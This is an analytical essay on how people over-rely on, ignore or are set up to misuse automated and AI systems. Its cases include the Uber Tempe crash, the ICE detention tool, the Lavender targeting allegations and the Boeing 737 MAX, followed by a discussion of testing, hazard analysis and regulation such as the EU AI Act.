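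Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes and a reviewer works an eight-hour shift without a break.

| Cases per shift | Time for each case | Cases she could check properly |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 10 minutes | 100% |
| 100 | 4.8 minutes | 48% |
| 400 | 1.2 minutes | 12% |
| 1,440 | 20 seconds | 3% |

If the system makes a mistake in one case in 100 and a proper check catches 80 per cent of mistakes, a reviewer with 400 cases per shift will face about four mistakes. If she checks 48 cases properly and approves the rest unchecked, she will catch about 0.4 mistakes on average, so a manager who sets that workload has decided to let most mistakes through.

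More time doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the information to check a system's output. Htin gives the example of a hospital that buys an AI system because it finds tumours in patterns that no doctor can see, and then asks doctors to verify its findings. He argues that the burden of checking approaches infinity in such a case, which overstates the problem, since a doctor could order a biopsy or a different scan. But she can't verify the finding by looking at the same image again, and if the hospital gives her no other way to check, her approval adds no evidence that the finding is correct.

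Reviewers may also lack authority in practice, even if the rules give it to them. Htin describes social workers who use predictive software in child welfare. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child comes to harm, but also for the discrimination if they follow it and it discriminates. A deployer can make this worse by demanding a written reason only when they disagree with the software.

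Other abuses arise when organisations try to get more value from a system they already own. A manager may cut staff because the software exists, assuming that the remaining operator only has to watch. A manager may also move the software to a new task. If a hospital starts using its sepsis score to decide who can leave intensive care, a nurse may take a low score to mean that a patient is well, when he could be recovering badly from a heart attack. The US Army made a similar mistake with its Patriot batteries in 2003.

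### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system, which did all the driving on a mapped route. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. According to the NTSB report, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads.

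| Time before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | Reclassifies her repeatedly, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Registers an emergency; holds back braking for one second and gives no alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
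| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely saw such pedestrians.

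The designers had delayed emergency braking because they feared false alarms, which could make the car brake violently for no reason. After the one-second delay, the system would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at about 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from Herzberg. To stop in that distance it needed a deceleration of

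19.3² / (2 × 22) ≈ 8.5 metres per second squared.

The system limited braking to 7 m/s², but police tests suggested that the car could average about 9 m/s² on that road. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit the pedestrian, but at much less than 39 mph. Uber's designers automated the ordinary driving and left the operator to handle the emergencies that the system couldn't resolve, without having it alert her when one began.

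Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, because its radar might interfere with Uber's. The Volvo system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 simulations run by Volvo, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record anything unusual. It then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and it gave both jobs to one person, which let the company run more cars. That operator had to look away from the road whenever she recorded something, and she no longer had a colleague beside her.

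The operator of the car that killed Herzberg had been streaming a television show on a phone, which an operator is less likely to do with a colleague in the next seat. The NTSB made a related point when it described the second operator as a reminder of the first one's duties. But a second person does not always help, as the crew experiment of 2000 showed.

By the Hand formula, the second operator was probably worth her cost. One loop of the route took about 23.5 minutes, so 50,000 loops took about 19,600 hours. At $30 an hour, a second operator for all those hours would have cost about $590,000. Counting a death as a $10 million loss, the expense was justified if it had at least a 6 per cent chance of preventing one death. The chance was probably at least that high, because Uber was testing unfinished software at up to 45 mph on streets where people regularly stepped into the road.

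Watching the operators would have cost even less. Each car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the video. If a supervisor had checked ten still images from random moments while the car was moving on the night of the crash, there would have been a 98 per cent chance that at least one showed the operator looking down (1 − 0.66¹⁰). One downward glance would have proved little, because the tablet was also on the centre console, but three or four out of ten would have given the supervisor reason to watch the video.

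The operator's reliance on the car was still misuse. Uber forbade phones, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding and prevent the crash. But Uber had recreated the conditions that make people monitor badly. The operator had to watch a system that almost always worked, and she had made the same trip 73 times without a crash.

After the crash, Uber went back to two operators, left Volvo's braking switched on and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds. It also stopped holding back emergency braking and reported no increase in false alarms. Uber was by then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is not quite a fair comparison with the old design. Still, the company could have had most of these safeguards earlier if it had accepted slower or smaller tests.

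### The immigration tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a computerised risk assessment since 2013 to help officers decide whether to detain or release someone whose immigration case is pending. A federal judge's opinion in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, a lawsuit brought in 2020, summarises the plaintiffs' allegations about the tool. It could originally recommend release, release on bond or detention without bond, or refer the decision to a supervisor. ICE allegedly removed the bond option in 2015 and the release option in mid-2017, so the tool could then only recommend detention or refer the decision to a supervisor.

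A tool that recommends detention for everyone gives an officer no information about whether a particular person will flee. The odds of flight are the same after the recommendation as before it, so an officer who gives it any weight is relying on it too much. If a tool instead recommended detention for 80 per cent of those who would flee and 20 per cent of those who wouldn't, a recommendation to detain would multiply the odds of flight by 4.

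Officers could still override the recommendation, according to the New York Civil Liberties Union, which sued with a public defenders' office. But The Intercept (2020) reported that the agency's New York office had departed from the tool's output less than 1 per cent of the time since 2017. The Bronx Times reported the effect on people whom the government itself had rated as low risk. The office released about 47 per cent of them between 2013 and June 2017, and 4 per cent from then until September 2019.

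This could be extreme automation bias, but the officers may instead have been obeying their managers, and the rate of overrides can't show which. The complaint also alleged that the New York office adopted a blanket policy of denying bond or release at about the same time. If officers were following that policy, they were not over-relying on the software, and they would have detained the same people without it. The software would then have been conveying a management decision, as the ban on manual driving did on the railway. Officers who detained people they had read were low risk would also have been disregarding the useful part of the assessment, because the policy made it irrelevant.

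Events after the lawsuit suggest that the policy mattered more than the tool. In March 2020 a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction that required the office to make individual decisions about release, as NYCLU (2020) announced. In NYCLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, the plaintiffs' lawyers accused the agency of continuing to use the tool. The two sides later settled, but the lawyers made a new submission in March 2025, which is recorded in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). They said that between January 2024 and February 2025 the office had released one person, offered bond to nobody and detained 99.8 per cent, which implies about 500 people in all. Those figures don't show what part the tool played, but they suggest that correcting a recommendation achieves little while managers still want everyone detained.

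### Target lists and twenty-second reviews

The most serious allegations of nominal review come from war. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system they said the army used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. Officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. They also said the army had checked a sample of the system's results and knew that about one in ten was wrong.

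The army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described its systems as tools that help analysts, who must examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders can't inspect the army's records, so it is hard to know how common such quick approvals were. A written duty to examine each target doesn't prove that analysts did so. Police forces had rules against relying on a face-recognition match alone, and police officers broke them.

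If the officers' account is right, a longer check would have saved lives and taken little time. A brief check that the target is male can't reveal that the system has identified the wrong man. Suppose that a five-minute check exposes half of the wrong identifications. If one identification in ten is wrong, 20 checks would take 100 minutes of an officer's time and spare, on average, one person whom the system had marked by mistake.

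An officer who approves such a target is misusing the system, because he has good reason to doubt it and doesn't act on that doubt. But he can't give himself more time to check. The commanders who set the pace would bear most of the responsibility, particularly because the laws of war require those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target.

### Vicious cycles

In 2008 John Lee, who co-wrote *Trust in Automation*, revisited the 1997 paper and described vicious cycles between people and automation. Managers' decisions change how operators behave, and managers' response to that behaviour can make it worse.

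In the invented ward, this leads to disuse through two decisions by managers, which respond to real problems but make the ward more dangerous. The managers first investigate the ten patients whom the software missed at the high alert threshold, and they lower the threshold. The software now misses only one patient, but because of the extra alerts, nurses reach 22 fewer patients than before. The managers then find 40 correct alerts that nobody answered, and they order nurses to write down a reason whenever they dismiss an alert. The paperwork takes time away from the bedside, so nurses answer even fewer alerts.

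A cycle towards misuse is harder to notice because everything seems to be going well. NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg wrote in a statement on the Tempe crash that Uber dropped the second operator partly because the tests were going so well. He called this complacency too. Managers, like operators, can stop checking a system because it has been working well.

Cutting the staff who watch a system can also make it look more reliable. Suppose it makes 100 mistakes a month, and two operators report 90 of them. The company removes one operator, and the other, who now has two jobs, reports 60. The managers see a third fewer reported mistakes and conclude that the software has improved, which encourages them to cut further. To avoid this, they need a measure of failure that doesn't depend on the operators, such as a regular review of a random sample of recordings.

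According to *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley traced all three errors to mismatched expectations among designers, managers and operators about how people will use the automation. This explanation fits the Uber case well, because the designers expected the operator to watch the road and keep her hands hovering over the wheel, and the managers had video that could have shown them this expectation was wrong. It is a poor fit for the immigration tool, since the plaintiffs allege that the managers got what they expected.

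### Error or negligence?

Abuse fits awkwardly among use errors because the people responsible may not operate the system themselves. The hospital manager never looks at a sepsis score, and the engineer who delayed Uber's braking was not in the car that night. If "using" a system includes deploying it and setting the rules for its use, a deployer's abuse is a use error in a broad sense. A developer's abuse is more naturally a design error. Investigators who look only for errors by users will overlook these people, which matters more than the label.

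Lawyers might call this kind of abuse negligence, since a decision made without due regard for others is close to the legal definition. But the term abuse is used here to explain why an operator failed, not to decide who is liable, so it also covers cases where nobody was negligent. For example, a hospital that installed the first ward alarms decades ago might have given its nurses so many alerts that they stopped responding, when nobody could have foreseen that result. A court would be right not to find the hospital negligent, but an engineer would still need to know that the alarms had caused the nurses to stop responding.

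Abuse is less clearly an error when managers know the risk, because some accept it for good reasons. The managers of a screening programme may know that its readers will miss some cancers that the AI misses, and introduce the AI anyway because it finds more cancers overall. They have given the readers' work due regard if they have weighed this up and also do what they reasonably can to reduce the number of cancers missed.

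Uber's managers did not make a considered trade of this kind. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against phones, and it dismissed nine of them. It therefore knew that operators used phones in moving cars, but it continued to review the videos only occasionally, usually after somebody reported a problem. If Herzberg's interests count as much as the company's, the decision was bad by the expected-loss test. It is fair to call it an error in that sense, but the word is misleading if it suggests that nobody could have known about the problem.

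The allegations against ICE go further. If its managers removed the release option because they wanted everyone detained, the altered tool worked as they intended, and the issue is whether the policy was lawful rather than whether the tool made errors. The judge's injunction suggests that the policy was probably unlawful. The case still counts as abuse, because the change reduced the officers' judgement to a formality, but it is close to malicious use.

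Htin would use negligence law to prevent abuse. He proposes that a deployer should count as negligent if it puts a person in the loop without designing the job around what people can do. If an AI system causes harm that nobody can explain, he would presume the developer was negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised safety standard. This would help victims, who rarely have access to the software and can't reconstruct what went wrong.

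The proposal is weak because a developer can formally comply with a standard and still sell software that sends a nurse more alerts than she can handle. Htin also wants systems to slow operators down, for example by making judges give their own reasons before they see a risk score, and would treat a high-stakes system as defective if the lack of such a step made operators complacent. The evidence for this is mixed, since deciding first did not help the veterinary radiologists recognise bad advice. A court that required the step everywhere could reduce misuse but increase disuse.

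### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator tends to absorb the blame, even if they had little control over the system. She calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the operator protects the system's reputation and that of the company behind it.

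Htin applies her idea to the Tempe crash. Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family, while prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2019, prosecutors had found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Nobody faced charges for the delayed braking, the missing second operator or the unwatched videos.

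The accident investigation drew a similar objection. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. A critique on the website Visual Expert called this highly surprising, because the NTSB had accepted that people are very poor at monitoring automation. It is odd to name one person's failure to watch as the cause if almost anyone would eventually stop watching.

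However, the operator knew that the rules forbade phones, and she still put hers by the console at the start of the trip and streamed a show throughout. Boredom explains why she was tempted, but most people can leave a phone in a bag. Operators elsewhere have also had real choices. The West Fargo police, for example, declined to charge Angela Lipps. Treating operators as helpless would insult those who do the job well and might give the others an excuse.

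An investigator can test how much choice an operator had by asking what a conscientious person would have done in the same position. A conscientious operator in the Uber car would probably have seen Herzberg in time, so the actual operator deserves some of the blame. Even a conscientious officer with 20 seconds to approve a target could not have checked it properly. He could only have refused to take part, which is a lot to ask of a junior officer. Most conscientious crews with the same training would also have fired on the Tornado.

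One party's share of the blame doesn't have to reduce another's. Herzberg might well have lived if either the operator had watched the road or Uber had left Volvo's braking switched on, so neither party can use the other's failure as a defence. Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, said the crash came at the end of "a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company, Insurance Journal (2019) reported. Htin's claim that blaming the driver absolved the system's design is therefore too strong. Courts also don't always make the operator pay all the damages, as the Key Largo verdict against Tesla showed.

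But how courts divide the cost affects what companies do next. Tschider points out that developers can limit their liability by contract and argue in court that the person in the loop was at fault. She would shift liability towards the people "outside the loop" who design and test the system. The figures for the second operator support her proposal. The $590,000 expense was justified if it had at least a 6 per cent chance of preventing a death. A company that expected to bear only a tenth of the loss, because the operator would take the rest of the blame, would find the expense worthwhile only if the chance was at least 59 per cent.

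## Why development practice overlooks the three errors

A company that expects the operator to take most of the blame has little financial reason to study how operators behave. Development teams also have habits that lead them to overlook the three errors. They tend to test the model without its users, count on the operator to catch its mistakes, prepare for attackers more than for ordinary users, hear little about disuse, and issue warnings where they could have changed the design. The evidence for these habits varies in strength, and each habit has a reasonable defence.

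### Testing the model without its users

Developers usually measure how often a model is right on cases with known answers. Such a test can't reveal misuse or disuse, because nobody is using the model. Saberi (2022), in *The Human Factor in AI Safety*, argues that most safety research stops at this stage, although the same software can be safe with one user and dangerous with another. In his example, an office worker trusts every email that a scam filter lets through. She is safer with a filter that misses few scams, even if it blocks more genuine messages. A colleague who ignores the filter gains nothing from either version.

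Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment that tested people and software together. In a simulation, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses monitored patients remotely. Each used vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details to rate their concern for ten patients from 0 to 10. They worked with no AI help, an AI prediction of the percentage chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, AI annotations of the relevant data, or both the prediction and the annotations.

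Accurate predictions improved participants' judgement by 50 to 60 per cent, and the most misleading ones worsened it by more than 100 per cent. A fall of more than 100 per cent is possible if a score can drop below zero. Suppose the score is the gap between a nurse's average concern for emergencies and her average concern for other patients. Unaided, she rates them 7 and 4, a gap of 3. If misleading predictions change her ratings to 5 and 5.3, the gap falls by 110 per cent to −0.3, and she is slightly more concerned about the other patients than about the emergencies.

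The annotations made little difference, even when they showed data that didn't support the prediction. Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, said that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else. Displaying the prediction less prominently might have worked better, but the result shows that giving people the means to verify advice doesn't guarantee that they will verify it.

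These results don't show that hospitals should avoid such software. If an accurate prediction adds 55 points to performance and a badly misleading one removes 110, the software helps on average as long as fewer than a third of its predictions are badly misleading. In addition, most participants were students, and no real patients depended on their assessments. The experiment is better evidence about how to test such software. If 25 people assess ten cases each and the software errs once in 100 cases, only two or three of the 250 assessments will involve an error. The researchers therefore recommend deliberately testing people with good, mediocre and poor predictions. A hospital can then weight the results by how often it expects each kind of prediction.

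The gap between a model's performance and its users' performance can be even larger with chatbots. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to respond to written medical scenarios as if they had happened at home. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

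| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People without a model chose a course of action about as well as people with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

The transcripts help to show where the models' knowledge was lost. On average, a relevant condition came up in about 69 per cent of conversations, roughly 26 percentage points less often than when the models read the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Participants then named a relevant condition in their answers at least 34 points less often than one came up in the conversations. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation,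 of which only 34 per cent were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones. Some users rejected good advice and others accepted bad advice, but many had no way to tell the difference.

Neither of the usual substitutes for human testing, exam questions and simulated patients, predicted how well real people would do with the models. In some scenarios, the models scored above 80 per cent on medical exam questions about the relevant conditions, while fewer than 20 per cent of their users succeeded. Patients simulated by language models did better than real people, and their results were only weakly related to real people's.

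The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and developers had released several newer generations of models by the time it was published. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The best argument for testing models alone is that a benchmark takes hours, while a large trial can take longer than a model stays on the market. But a smaller test can still be useful. Most earlier studies by the Ohio State laboratory had 20 to 30 participants, which is too few to measure a rare error precisely but enough to discover that people follow a red bar.

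Medical researchers already have some guidelines for studying how people use AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* points to DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early studies of AI in clinical use that emphasises human factors, and to two guidelines for clinical trials that cover how people and AI interact. These guidelines improve the studies researchers carry out, but don't require developers to do any.

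### Counting the operator as a safeguard

A developer who has tested only the model may still assume that a person will catch its errors. This assumption can dominate a safety calculation. Suppose a system fails dangerously once in 100,000 uses, and the developer assumes that operators recover from 999 in 1,000 failures. The expected accident rate is

1/100,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100 million uses.

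If operators actually recover from only half the failures, the rate is 1 in 200,000, which is 500 times higher. Better test results for the machine would not reveal the mistake.

Boeing made a mistake of this kind with the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which used no machine learning and pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set the software off repeatedly. The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing's safety assessment had assumed pilots would recognise the problem and counter it. Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots reacted to an unwanted nose-down movement, but it had not simulated the sensor failure itself, which sets off several alerts at the same time. The crews in both crashes faced those alerts and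 did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

Boeing also had evidence against its assumption. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would react within four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012.

On the flight before the first crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, but the crew landed safely with help from another pilot riding in the cockpit. Operators in many industries correct machine failures, often without leaving any record, so developers can reasonably count on them to some extent. Boeing's mistake was to assume a success rate for pilots instead of testing the failure as they would experience it.

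*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to give a way to examine such an assumption. Anyone who controls a process needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe its state, and an accurate model of how it behaves. The 737 MAX crews had the right goal but lacked much of the other three. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so they had no accurate model of what was moving the nose. Competing alerts made the aircraft's state hard to read. In the second crash, the crew cut off the electric motor that MCAS was using, as Boeing had instructed after the first, but at that speed they couldn't turn the manual wheel enough to correct the aircraft. Developers can check for the same four conditions before counting a nurse or a driver as a safeguard.

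A 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone gives general evidence on how much a person adds to an AI system. It combined 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together.

| Comparison | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Person and AI together, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person and AI together, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
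| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |

Which row matters depends on the decision. A hospital that wants to help its nurses should compare nurses who have the software with nurses who don't, and on average the software helped. A developer who adds a person to catch the software's errors should compare the pair with the software alone. Where the software alone did better than the person alone, adding the person usually made the results worse. A reviewer who wrongly overturns many minor decisions but stops one disastrous decision may still be worth having, though average accuracy may not reflect her contribution.

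Later studies have had mixed results. In the Oxford trial, people with a chatbot did worse than the chatbot alone and no better than people without one, so they did not get even the usual benefit of AI. Bean and colleagues also cite a study in which physicians with a language model only slightly outperformed those without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. But in the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved clinicians' diagnoses whether it gave its opinion first or second, and screening in the Swedish trial found more cancers with AI than without it. These results vary too much for a developer to assume what effect adding a person will have in a particular job.

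### Preparing for attackers

Companies that discuss AI risks in public say more about people who mean harm than about people who rely on a system too much. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 risks. Among the 100 largest companies:

| Risk | Companies that acknowledged it |
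|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% |
| Unreliable or insufficiently capable AI | 18% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% |
| None of the 24 risks | 32% |

The researchers estimated that only 1.5 per cent of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledged overreliance. The share acknowledging misuse in the 1997 sense may be even lower, because the overreliance category also includes emotional dependence on chatbots.

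The risk companies acknowledged most often was discrimination, which can occur without malice, so they don't think only about attackers. Discrimination has been the subject of lawsuits and news stories for years, and companies may just be acknowledging risks that have already caused public embarrassment. The survey measures what companies publish, which may differ from what their engineers do. A carmaker could study drivers' attention carefully and never mention it in an annual report. The sample also leaves out developers that are not listed on a stock exchange, such as OpenAI.

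Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) give a similar explanation in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, arguing that safety work is good at noticing shocking outputs and vivid attacks but less prepared for plausible errors that pass through ordinary work. An obviously broken system rarely spreads widely, but a system that is usually right earns people's trust, and its failures may be too rare to correct that trust. The paper presents no new data, but the experiments on complacency support its point about trust.

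Putting attackers first may nevertheless be the right priority. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about the same 24 risks. They rated weapons and cyberattacks among the most severe for the next five years, while overreliance came only 20th. An attacker, unlike an overworked nurse, looks for the worst harm a system can do and keeps trying when a defence stops him.

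But a developer can't decide how to divide its effort from a severity ranking alone, because small harms can add up. Suppose an attack that would kill 100,000 people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, for an expected loss of 10 lives a year. If overreliance on AI caused one extra death every 100 years in each of 5,000 hospitals, it would kill 50 people a year, and no single hospital would notice a pattern. These figures are invented, and other figures would favour work on attacks. To apply the expected-loss test, a developer has to estimate the losses from both.

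The experts seem to have had concerns about overreliance that the severity scale didn't capture. When each chose the three risks that worried them most, overreliance ranked eighth. They also judged health care highly vulnerable to it. For most of the 24 risks, they assigned users at most moderate responsibility for dealing with the problem and assigned much more to the developers of general-purpose models.

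### What developers don't hear about disuse

None of the 24 risks in these two surveys is disuse, so the surveys could not count the companies that acknowledged it or the experts who worried about it. The wider problem is that developers learn mostly from the failures people report to them.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The interviewees said there was no rigorous way to find such risks after a launch unless users, journalists or outside auditors reported them. These groups seldom report disuse, because the software appears to have worked.

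Software can give developers better data than this by recording every alert an operator dismisses, but that record alone doesn't identify the patients who needed help. On the invented ward with the low threshold, nurses couldn't tell true alerts from false ones, and they left about 2,038 of the 5,094 alerts unanswered. About 1,998 of those were false, and the other 40 or so were for patients who went without help. A developer who saw that 98 per cent of the dismissed alerts were false could conclude that the nurses were filtering them well. To find the missed patients, somebody has to match dismissed alerts with later diagnoses, and usually only the hospital holds both.

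The choice of measure can also make disuse look like success. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* warns that a fall in prescribing can look safe in crude figures when doctors are withholding treatment that patients need. If a developer counts only the harm that results from following a system's advice, an operator who never follows it will appear to cause no harm.

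### Warnings in place of design

When a developer does foresee misuse, the easiest response is to tell people not to do it. On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, when his Tesla, with Autopilot switched on, drove into a lorry crossing the road. Dobbe recounts that Tesla's first statement heavily emphasised the driver's duty to stay engaged and keep his hands on the wheel. In 2017, almost two years before the Key Largo crash, the NTSB published its finding that Autopilot's design had permitted overreliance by letting the driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

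A warning can still be useful. It takes little effort to add and gives careful operators information they need, and the developer of a general-purpose model can't redesign every workplace that uses it. But a warning also changes who appears to be at fault. An operator who ignores it has broken a rule, and the developer can show that it gave the warning, so it has less reason to ask why sensible people ignore it.

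Safety engineers have long-established methods for asking such questions before a product is finished. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists what each part or step should do and how it could fail. The team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, its likelihood and how hard it would be to detect, and multiplies the three scores to set priorities. An FMEA of the invented sepsis software might include these rows:

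| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse ignores a correct alert | 9 | 6 | 9 | 486 |
| A nurse accepts a wrong low score | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| The software gives no alert for a patient with sepsis | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| The screen loads slowly | 2 | 9 | 1 | 18 |

The two use errors come first, but only if somebody thinks to list them. A team that goes through the software's functions one by one may never write down what the nurse does. Multiplying the scores can also mislead, because a deadly failure scored 9, 1 and 2 would get the same priority as the slow screen. This is another reason to begin with severity, as the FDA advises.

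System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses to avoid and maps the controllers, including people and organisations, and what each one controls. For each controller, the team asks how a missing, wrong or badly timed action could be unsafe. For example, a nurse might fail to call the doctor, call him to the wrong patient or call too late. Because the map includes the managers who set the threshold and the staffing, STPA is better suited than FMEA to finding abuse.

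AI teams seem to use formal hazard analysis rarely. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people who worked on complex systems or taught others to build them. The interviewees said such analysis happened mainly in regulated industries. Some organisations had avoided looking for hazards because a written record could make them culpable. One company liked a new method but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. On another team, colleagues left a designer out of discussions about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title", though he may have known the most about how people would use the product.

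Rismani and colleagues found similar pressures. Product teams earn credit for launches, so a review that delays one works against their interests. Some companies made ethical review optional, and reviewers could lack the authority to act on what they found. Interviewees thought FMEA and STPA could give their work useful structure but expected trouble fitting them into a fast-moving industry. These were first impressions, formed after about five minutes' introduction to each method and ten minutes' discussion.

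Developers have a fair complaint about the timing of hazard analysis. It works best before the design is settled, but an AI team may not know what its model can do until it has trained it, and the next version may behave differently. One of Martelaro's interviewees said that as soon as a review ends, it has to start again. This is a stronger argument against analysing every detail of the model than against analysing the operator's job, because a team can find out how many patients a nurse looks after, and how long she takes to reach a bed, before training a model.

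Developers seem to neglect users despite believing that they matter. Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems*, surveyed 29 professionals about the requirements teams write before building a system. Most agreed that these should cover all the human-centred aspects the researchers listed, such as users' needs and how the system handles errors. But most recorded requirements with ordinary office software or a standard diagramming language, and the researchers judged most current tools poorly equipped for AI. Google, Apple and Microsoft have all published advice on designing AI around people, and Google's guide warns against explanations that lead users to trust a system too much. But a team may have to delay a launch to follow such advice, which is harder than publishing it.

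All three studies are small, and they describe practice in 2023 or earlier. Only eight of the 37 people Martelaro and colleagues approached took part, perhaps because the subject was sensitive. Rismani's interviewees mostly came from large technology companies that already employed people to assess risks, so practice elsewhere could well be worse. However, people whose job is to argue for more safety work may overstate the obstacles.

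### Where the rules already require this work

In some industries, regulators expect developers to do human-factors work. In its 2016 guidance, the FDA asks makers of medical devices to test the finished product with at least 15 people from each group of users. Participants work under realistic conditions on the tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm. If one user in ten makes a particular mistake, a test with 15 users has a 79 per cent chance of revealing it (1 − 0.9¹⁵). If one in 100 does, the chance is 14 per cent.

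Such tests reveal confusing buttons more reliably than they reveal complacency. In the 1993 flight simulation, people's monitoring deteriorated only after about 20 minutes, when the automation's reliability stayed constant and they had other work to do. A short test in which users give the device their full attention would miss this. A manufacturer could follow the guidance and still learn little about how a nurse will use the software after three months.

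Some medical software also avoids these requirements, because a 2016 US law exempts certain software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software. The exemption therefore relies on the operator as a safeguard. In the Ohio State experiment, participants could see the data behind the case but still followed the prediction over the data.

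The international standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise in road vehicles even when nothing has broken. It applies to driver assistance as well as fully automated cars. Manufacturers who follow it must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car steers well. The standard excludes "feature abuse", meaning deliberate alteration of how a system operates, which is yet another sense of "abuse". However, such a standard binds manufacturers only if a law, regulator or contract requires them to follow it.

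The EU's AI Act applies to more industries. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess the risks from its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and to consider what knowledge and training the provider can expect the deployer to have. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively and remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on its output. Another article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If regulators enforce this last duty, it would rule out some of the worst forms of abuse.

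The Act is weaker on disuse. Article 14 mentions overreliance but not underreliance. It requires that people be able to disregard or override the system, but it does not require anyone to check whether they do so wisely. Teaching people about automation bias is also a limited remedy, because it reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. Article 9 requires testing but makes tests in real-world conditions optional, so a provider might meet its testing duty largely with the kind of benchmark that failed to predict the Oxford results.

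None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

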